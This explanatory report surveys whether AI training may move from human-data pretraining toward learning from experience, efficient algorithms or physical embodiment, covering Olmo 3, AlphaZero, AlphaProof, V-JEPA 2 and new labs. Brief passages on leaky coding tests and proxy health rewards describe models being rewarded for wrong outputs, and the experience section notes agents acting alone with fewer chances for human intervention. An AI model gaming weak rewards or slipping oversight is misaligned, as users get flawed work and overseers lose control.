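# Will AI shift toward data-efficient and embodied learning, and who would lead if it did?

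## How today's models learn, and what a shift would change

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. What a model can do depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks, most of them digital, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that earned a reward. Some researchers expect progress from this approach to stall, and the next large advance to come from systems that learn from their own experience, from the physical world, or from far fewer examples. Others think the current approach will be enough. Which view is right affects who builds the strongest AI, because a company or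 country with an advantage in one way of learning may be poorly equipped for another.

### One coding task through both stages

Frontier labs (the developers of the strongest general models, in December 2026 chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) keep most of their training methods private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data, code and settings for every stage of training a model with 32 billion weights. The model is small by frontier standards, and the proportions at a big lab may well differ, but this is the clearest view of the two stages that an outsider can get.

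One example task is to write a function that takes a list of dates and returns the length of the longest run of consecutive days.

During pretraining nobody sets the model this task. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.93 trillion of them: 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the small remainder mostly mathematics. Getting there took a lot of throwing away. The team cut 252.6 billion crawled web documents to 9.7 billion by removing spam, non-English pages and duplicates. Somewhere in the code portion sit functions that loop over a list, compare neighbours and keep a running count, and the model learns to predict them one token at a time. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, an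 average over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was nine tenths, it adds 0.11. Developers compute the same average on text the model has not seen and call it pretraining loss; lower is better. The formula doesn't measure whether a program works, so a file with a bug trains the model just as a working one does.

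The resulting model can plausibly continue a half-written function but is not yet good at writing one on request. So the Olmo team next trained it to imitate about 2.25 million worked examples with the reasoning written out, many of them by other models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to pass on skill. Imitation stopped helping fairly soon. When the team kept training a 7-billion-weight development version to copy answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it instead to prefer those same answers over a much weaker model's answers raised the score to 72.9.

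Our function appears as a problem to solve only in the RL stage. It comes with test cases: an empty list should return 0, and three consecutive days in scrambled order should return 3. The model writes several attempts, a separate program runs each one against the tests, and an attempt earns 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. A reward that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, gives the usual reason for preferring this kind of reward, which is that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the developers didn't have to train a second model to estimate quality. That second model's errors could have obscured the signal.

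The arithmetic of the update is simple. Training compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Say the model makes eight attempts at the dates function and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Ettinger and colleagues dropped such groups from training. RL of this kind therefore needs tasks that the model already gets right occasionally, and pretraining provides that initial ability.

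Olmo's RL stage used about 105,000 prompts, some 23,000 of them coding problems, a tiny amount of data next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Most of that stage's compute went to generating the model's attempts at the prompts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The team used 20 machines to generate attempts for every eight that trained the model on them. Even so, building the pretrained base took over 90% of the total compute by the team's account, and about 47 of the 56 days. That share excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, chiefly for the later stages, which came to another 4.9 million GPU-hours according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the same models' energy use.

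The reliability of a verifiable reward depends on the verifier. MBPP, a popular set of beginner Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training with those tests to training with roughly a hundred per problem. A wrong program that passes weak tests will pass them every time, so the model is repeatedly rewarded for the same mistake. Models still improved under both sets of tests.

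### How much the second stage adds

Judging by the available numbers, reinforcement learning (RL) improves models quite a lot. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a base model solved 31.9% of 270 held-out software problems on the first try. Imitation training raised that to 35.2%, and RL to 43.0%. RL with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached 39.6%, and refinements to the reward supplied the rest. The base model already solved 46.7% when allowed eight tries, so part of what RL did was make the model reliable at things it could do occasionally. That was not the whole effect, since the eight-try figure also rose, to 60.7%.

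At the frontier the effect looks larger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. The two models score about 129 and 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. The best score on that index was rising by 6 points a year before the first RL-trained "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. At the earlier rate, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken three years instead of eleven months.

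In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes from the first stage, training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that the many other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. This is compatible with the numbers above, because a later stage can multiply what a model does and still depend wholly on the earlier training.

### What would count as a new paradigm

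A paradigm is the basic recipe developers use to train the strongest AI systems of a period. The present one is pretraining on human-made data followed by RL, largely on tasks with verifiable rewards. People often announce new paradigms. One way to test these claims is to ask whether a developer could throw away all or nearly all of the human-made data and still train a frontier model. If not, the new method is an addition to the present paradigm.

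By this test, the arrival of RL in 2024 was an addition rather than a change, even though it more than doubled the pace of progress on Epoch's index. A robot controller built on a pretrained image-and-text model is also an addition. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving through use after its release, is probably one too, as long as the model starts out pretrained. A system that reached the frontier through its own trial and error would be a change, and so would an algorithm that matched today's skill with a thousandth of today's text, because 99.9% of the corpus would no longer be needed. A tenfold saving is harder to classify, and there is no agreed threshold.

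The test sorts recipes by what they depend on, not by importance. An addition can still change the order of the leading companies, and a true change could arrive slowly enough that no company's ranking falls.

### Less data, own experience, a body

Forecasts of a shift often combine three claims: future models will need much less data, they will learn from the results of their own actions, and they will learn through a real or simulated body that acts in a physical world. People naturally group these claims because human children learn in all three ways at once. But the example of children doesn't show which of the three is responsible for how well they learn, and a machine can easily have one without the others.

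AlphaZero is the clearest example of learning from experience. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of a board game but no human games. For each position, a neural network proposed moves and estimated the result of the game, and a search of 800 simulated continuations improved on the proposed moves. The program played both sides to the end. Training then adjusted the network so that its proposals moved closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it.

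AlphaZero had no body and used a great deal of data. It trained a separate network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the chess network played about 240 times as many, not counting the continuations it simulated before each move. This was possible because the rules provided a perfect simulator and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games. Few activities outside games have either such complete rules or a clear score.

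A robot controller trained on 300,000 hours of people demonstrating household and factory tasks would be embodied but far from data-efficient, since 300,000 hours is about 34 years of continuous demonstration. It would copy records of human behaviour, much as a language model does in pretraining, so strictly speaking it would not learn from experience either.

In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for data-efficient learning without appealing to robots or trial and error. A model trains on trillions of tokens, while a person becomes reasonably intelligent on orders of magnitude less. Gu infers that some algorithm, training objective or architecture must exist that learns more from each example. A text model built that way could learn from a modest library without physically interacting with anything. Gu's argument shows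 that better learners are possible, but it is weaker on whether one can be built from text alone, because humans, the only known example, also learn with their hands.

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks is already a narrow form of learning from experience. The model acts, a test returns a result, and training updates the model based on that result. People who forecast an age of experience expect models to go well beyond this and learn from long stretches of activity in the world, where no test suite exists.

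### Who leads, and in what

People measure a developer's lead over its rivals either by how many months ahead its capabilities are or by what it has that rivals can't copy quickly: computing power, data, skilled staff, and the revenue that pays for the rest.

Gaps on Epoch's index can be roughly converted into months. At 14 points a year, one point is a little under a month of progress. By that measure, leads have become short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

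Compute gives less of a lead than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and training OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are right, Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute and still scored three points lower. Eight months after GPT-5, the Chinese company DeepSeek came within a point of its score with roughly a seventh of its estimated compute. Knowing how to use compute clearly matters too, and the staff who have that knowledge can change employers.

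As of December 2026, Anthropic's released models are narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its index. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 17 November that it was not quite level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 across various benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 series is advancing quickly, is the other frontier lab.

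The gap between the leaders and everyone else changes from month to month. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, before those releases, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's scored 161.7. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best. That put it four to five months behind the top, though the error bars on Anthropic's and Moonshot's scores just about touch.

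A shift in how models learn would change the value of these holdings. A huge private store of text is an asset only while training requires huge amounts of text. Robots working in factories give their owners little advantage in today's race, but that advantage could become large if the next stage of training required physical bodies.

### Four positions

The experience view holds that human-made data can take a system roughly as far as people have gone, and that to go further it must learn from the consequences of its own actions. David Silver, first author on the AlphaZero paper, argued this with Richard Sutton in a 2025 essay on an "era of experience". The embodiment view holds that models lack contact with the physical world, which text describes in little detail and which a system may have to sense and act on before it can plan well. Gu holds the efficiency view, that the learning algorithm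 itself is wasteful and someone will find a better one.

The opposing view is that the current approach is enough, or will produce whatever replaces it. Its supporters can point to recent pretraining results. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. If he is right, even a real change of paradigm might begin inside the labs that lead the current one.

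Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can settle. Are developers running short of useful data, or getting more out of what they have? Does practice on tasks with checkable answers make models better at work without them? Can a released model keep learning on the job without losing what it knew? In robotics, does a controller keep improving with more demonstrations, as a language model does with more text, or does it stall? The efficiency view and the view that today's training methods will lead to the discovery of their successor could both be right about the science. Their supporters would then disagree only about who will reach the better algorithm first.

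## The case for learning from experience instead of human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, is the best-known statement of the experience view. Sutton invented many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that copies people can become competent at most of what people do, but that human data doesn't contain the theorems, technologies and scientific results that nobody has found yet. They also think that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will.

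An improving model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for making synthetic data, so the data has to improve as the model does. Silver and Sutton propose getting it from the model's own actions and their results, and they expect it to eventually far exceed human data in quantity.

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, though part of that may come from machine-generated data. Models pretrained on human text and then improved with RL have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so starting from human data doesn't permanently limit what a model can do. Silver and Sutton could fairly answer that RL is what got these models past the limit.

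### Streams, actions, rewards and plans

When a conversation with a chatbot ends, little of it carries over to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which it keeps adapting and works toward long-term goals. Their example is a health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices. It would follow the person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the trends.

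Besides exchanging text with people, the agent would run code, use a computer through the same interface people use, read environmental sensors, or operate a telescope or a laboratory's robot arm. Most of this wouldn't require the agent to have its own body.

Learning from experience differs from learning from human data mainly in its rewards. In much of today's training, a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe after reading it. Alternatively, someone could bake the cake, eat it and report whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of reward grounded, because it measures the recipe's result. A human supplies the signal in both cases, but only the eater's report can teach the system that a recipe the expert thought was wrong tastes wonderful.

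Planning would change too. Today's reasoning models work through problems in written language, in ways that developers modelled on human thought. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thinking, and they worry that systems trained to imitate people will inherit their mistakes. A system trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and imitating those experts more accurately wouldn't have helped. People got past such ideas by running experiments. The agent would test its ideas with a world model, which learns to predict how the environment will change after an action. Before recommending a gym, for instance, the health assistant could predict the effect on the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model if the prediction was wrong. Silver and Sutton accept that such systems may be harder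 to interpret, and that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

### The bitter lesson, and whether a language model has a goal

The essay builds on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. The breakthrough comes from search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper. In 1997, massive search beat the world chess champion while most computer chess researchers were trying to encode what people understood about the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

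People who favour scaling up language models cite this essay too, since pretraining is a general method that turns huge amounts of computation into skill. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite, so their reliance on human knowledge may eventually hold them back.

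The negative half of the lesson fits language models less well. In the speech systems that lost, researchers chose the relevant knowledge and wrote it in by hand. Language models learn from text by a general method and, unlike the hand-built systems, have kept improving with more computation. Sutton has also said that the lesson describes one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

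He made that remark in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, where he also raised an objection that would hold even if text never ran out. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen if it says that. When a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's weights don't change, so it has no way to find out that it was wrong.

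Patel replied that a model trained by RL to solve Olympiad problems surely has the goal of solving them. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that a system can compute the consequences of a step in mathematics, while it has to learn them in the empirical world. RL does adjust a model to the results of its actions, so Sutton's objection applies mainly to pretraining. His other complaint, that a model stops learning once developers release it, still applies to models trained by RL.

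### Two precedents from DeepMind

Silver and Sutton count AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games, as a precedent because its data improved as its play did. It always played against itself, so the games never became too easy, and its search usually found a slightly better move than its network first suggested. It also found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play them. Sutton, who plays chess, was struck by how it gave up pieces for positional advantages that took a long time to produce a benefit.

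How much did it help to leave out the human games? Sequoia's partners Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, compare two of AlphaZero's predecessors. AlphaGo, which learned first from human games, had a rating of about 3,700 on the Elo scale. AlphaGo Zero, which used none, passed 5,000. The Elo formula turns a gap of 1,300 points into an expected score for the weaker player:

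expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(1300/400)) ≈ 1/1,800

That is about one win in 1,800 games. But DeepMind also redesigned the network between the two programs, so the human games can't account for the whole gap. The result does show that a Go program can do without human games.

AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics, which has no opponent to play against and, at the start, offered few formal problems to practise on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its two networks. The first translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this produced about 80 million problems. A bad translation does little harm because it usually still gives AlphaProof a precise statement to try to prove or disprove.

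The second network looks for proofs. At each point, it is given a goal and the facts already proved, and it chooses a tactic, a standard step that Lean can carry out. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. One tactic rewrites the numbers as 2m and 2n, another proposes m + n as half of the sum, and a third checks the arithmetic. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise. Training follows AlphaZero's method, so the network learns from the proofs its own search finds.

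For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each problem and ran further RL on just those variants. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest.

AlphaProof's proof-finding network, though, started as a pretrained language model, which DeepMind fine-tuned on mathematics, Lean and code before the RL began. Silver and Sutton contrast about 100,000 human-written formal proofs with the hundred million that the system then generated, but this comparison leaves out the text used in pretraining. By the test in the previous section, AlphaZero's recipe would be a new paradigm if it worked outside games, while AlphaProof's is an addition to the present one. AlphaProof is good evidence that a pretrained system can learn from experience to go beyond its human examples, but it doesn't show that a system can do without pretraining.

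### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build what he calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the company's first investment round, describe a system with no pretraining and no human data, which would discover everything from basic motor skills upward "in a world built to teach it". This goes well beyond the 2025 essay, in which agents would learn predominantly from experience but could still use a small amount of human data.

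Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money. The round was Europe's largest seed financing, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement from Cooley, the company's lawyers. Google, Nvidia and the British government took part, Muvija M reported for Reuters. Sovereign AI (2026), the government's investment fund, is also offering access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

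RL puts more strain on memory and on the links between chips than pretraining does, because the system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop. Nvidia has assigned engineers to work on this with Ineffable. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Ineffable would run Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud service. Google therefore has a stake in the alternative to its own language models and rents out the machines for it.

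In September the company gave six new hires the title of cofounder. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company was then ten months old and had no product. News coverage since the launch has been about money, chips and staff, and seems to include no technical results. For now, Ineffable shows that serious investors think the idea is worth a billion dollars, which is weak evidence that it works.

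Sutton left Keen, the lab of the programmer John Carmack, in July 2026, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

### Most tasks have no simulator and no score

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and other closed problems with precisely defined rewards, but never extended that success to open-ended problems. This limitation is a large part of why the field turned to human data.

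Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of things to measure, such as exam results, costs, error rates and energy use. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a single number, which the agent would try to raise. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust how the network combines the signals, so a little human input could guide a lot of learning. But between corrections the agent is still optimising a stand-in for what the user wants. In coding, agents already get rewarded for wrong programs when the tests are weak, and good tests for someone's health are much harder to write. Silver and Sutton admit that their scheme doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

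Many rewards also arrive very late. Patel's example was a startup founder who might wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton's reply was temporal difference learning, a method he invented, in which the system learns a value function V that estimates the total future reward from any situation. Each step then produces a learning signal right away:

signal = reward now + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

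Here γ is a number at or just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. In chess the only reward comes at the end of the game. But if capturing a rook raises the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the signal with γ at 1 is +0.2, which reinforces the capture immediately.

This works only if V is roughly right. A chess program can learn V from millions of finished games, but a founder sees very few companies through to the end. An agent with so few outcomes to learn from would have to generalise from other experience, and Sutton told Patel that the field has no good automated methods for that.

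Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay together, now appear to disagree about simulators. Silver's company plans to train agents in simulated worlds. Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, partly because the world contains other minds. When the hosts brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation, Javed answered that this takes a large team of engineers to keep fixing the simulator whenever it doesn't match the road. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it.

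That requires a lot of real experience, which is slow to gather. Silver and Sutton note that nobody can finish a drug trial overnight. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch on a dungeon game. It reached 71% of the maximum score after 20 billion steps, which would take about 630 years at one step per second. Silver therefore needs simulators rich enough to teach general skills, and Sutton needs an algorithm that learns from far less experience, but neither has publicly shown one yet.

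### Human data may simply be the faster start

Patel's main objection, which a simple calculation supports, was that imitation gives a model reasonable first guesses, and these produce the occasional successes that RL needs. An untrained model picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 1 in 10²⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular 50-token function. Many different functions would pass the tests, but far too few to change the outcome, so every attempt would fail.

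AlphaZero avoided this problem because when two beginners play each other, one can still win, so there is something to learn from even when both play terribly. Programming and proving theorems don't have this feature. A designer could start with very easy tasks and gradually raise the difficulty, as a world "built to teach" presumably would, but then people are putting their knowledge into the lessons.

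Sutton replied to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers get locked into that approach and more scalable methods overtake them. If he's right, the problem is researchers' habits, and a lab that knew about it could pretrain a model and still put most of its effort into learning from experience. DeepMind did roughly that with AlphaProof and with AlphaStar, which imitated human games before it improved by playing.

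In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then to build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

By 2026, Sutton sounded more relaxed about prior knowledge. He told Sequoia's hosts that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that future robots won't need to start from scratch because their makers can copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning. But if agents can inherit knowledge by copying, developers need to supply the initial knowledge only once, and it could come from a pretrained language model.

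## The case for learning from the physical world

Silver and Sutton want a system to learn from the results of its own actions, which a Go board or a proof checker can supply. Other researchers think the experience has to come from the physical world. They think text captures little of reality because writers leave out what readers already know from having a body, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato or what a towel does when someone lifts it by one corner. Without that common sense, they argue, a system can't plan anything that involves real objects.

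Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for neural networks that now power much of computer vision, is the best-known advocate of this view. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called today's systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. He said an agent should choose actions by predicting their consequences, which almost none of today's agents can do. He wants to give them a world model to make those predictions. As evidence that something is missing, he notes that no car can drive itself everywhere, no robot does the housework, and no machine can match a house cat.

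That evidence is about embodiment, and LeCun's criticism has held up less well on other points. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said language models lack four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. They have since found mathematical proofs, which is hard to explain if they cannot reason.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet image collection, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her essay *From Words to Worlds*. The University of Virginia's *Spatial Intelligence* quotes her as writing in November 2025 that the best models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

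Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, go further and argue that an agent has to act on its surroundings and learn from how they react. They cite a 1963 experiment in which two kittens shared a carousel. One moved it by walking, while the other rode along and saw the same things. Only the walking kitten's vision developed normally. The experiment is good evidence that perception depends on action, but it didn't test intelligence in general.

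Their definition of embodiment doesn't require vision, and it is broad enough to include a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it. It would also include a language-model assistant that kept learning from its users, as an agent embodied in a world of symbols. On that definition, their argument is hard to distinguish from Silver and Sutton's. LeCun and Li make the more distinctive claim that the agent's world has to be the physical one.

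### Counting what a child sees

LeCun's most famous argument compares a child with a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child's brain has received:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun said in a July talk, covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person about 400,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has received about that much raw data through sight alone, roughly what the largest models get from text.

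The inputs to this calculation are rough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that a model's training text totals 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which meant the child had received about 50 times as much data as the model. Two years later, the two amounts were equal. Some estimates of the optic nerve's capacity are lower still, at one to ten megabits a second, which would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes.

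Bytes also measure how much data a channel carries, not how much anyone learns from it. An hour of staring at a nursery wall counts as much as an hour of watching someone cook. LeCun acknowledges that video is redundant but says it is full of information about how the world works. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses from birth to adulthood. LeCun's total for just four years would be about 30 trillion tokens, at three or four bytes per token. Nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is useful for learning, so we can't conclude much from either estimate.

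### Predicting a scene without drawing it

Video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, so a model that predicts each pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

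In 2022, LeCun proposed a solution called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of the picture itself. The method worked first on still images, where it needed much less computation than its rivals, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). At Meta, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues scaled it up for video in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

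The first step is to encode. The program cuts a short clip into small patches and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the representations of the hidden patches. The correct answers come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole clip:

loss = average of |predicted representation − actual representation| over the hidden patches

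Because the encoder is learning too, it can drop unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving ball. But it could also drop everything by giving every patch the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. The slow copy, which the loss doesn't adjust directly, is meant to prevent this.

At this stage the model has learned only from observation. To let it plan, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on videos of a robot arm. This predictor takes the arm's position, a proposed movement and the representation of the current frame, and predicts the representation of the next frame.

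The program plans by searching over possible movements. Someone supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The program then draws 800 random movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each result is from the goal. It draws another batch close to the best ones, and after ten rounds the arm makes the resulting movement. The camera then takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement took 16 seconds to choose, and nobody had to define a reward.

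### A robot arm with 62 hours of data

V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, and then on less than 62 hours of robot data. The robot videos had no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded. Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an early vision-language-action model they had trained to imitate demonstrations from the same collection of robot data.

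| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each lab ran ten trials per task, so small gaps mean little, but most of these gaps are large. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, which took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place. That supports LeCun's case against generating video, although the team gave Cosmos only a tenth as many samples to search.

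For the pick-and-place tasks, the team gave the robot two pictures besides the final one, showing the object in its grip and the object near its destination. The program switched between the pictures on a fixed schedule. Planning the whole task without the extra pictures would have been much harder, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially as the robot plans further ahead. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, so the team tried different positions by hand until one worked.

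The model was better at predicting people's actions. Given kitchen videos that stopped one second before an action, it included the right action among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the previous record. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

The most impressive part of the result is that V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data. But it also trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and it needed photographs of the steps in between for tasks like fetching a cup, which a four-year-old can do without them. V-JEPA 2 had only about a billion weights and processed video at low resolution, so a larger version might do much better. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million clips, with nothing else changed, raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one point. If children's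 main advantage over language models were the amount of visual data they receive, V-JEPA 2 should have come closer to a child's abilities than it did. Perhaps children learn more from each hour, or perhaps it matters that they act while they learn, as Paolo and colleagues argue.

In late May 2026, researchers associated with LeCun released preprints that offered a proof supporting JEPA's training target, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In the same work, they found that current models are still brittle.

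### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, because Meta was focusing on catching up in language models. He also expected the first customers for world models to be in industry, running factories and engines, which isn't Meta's business. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), started in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026). The company, then less than three months old, was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

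AMI plans to build systems that understand the world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. LeCun says AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-author of V-JEPA 2 who is now AMI's vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase". He disclosed no product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

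Li co-founded World Labs in 2024. It had raised $230 million by that September and announced another $1 billion in February 2026. Unlike AMI, it builds models that generate scenes, and it has a product, a tool that makes 3D worlds from text, images, video or a rough layout (World Labs, *Marble*, 2025). In June 2026 the company argued in an essay that simulators, not video renderers, are the path to spatial intelligence (reported in Tech Times, *Feifei Li's World Labs Splits World Model Into Three Types*, 2026). The next month it bought SceniX, a robot-simulation company (discussed in Li, Li and Casado, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, 2026).

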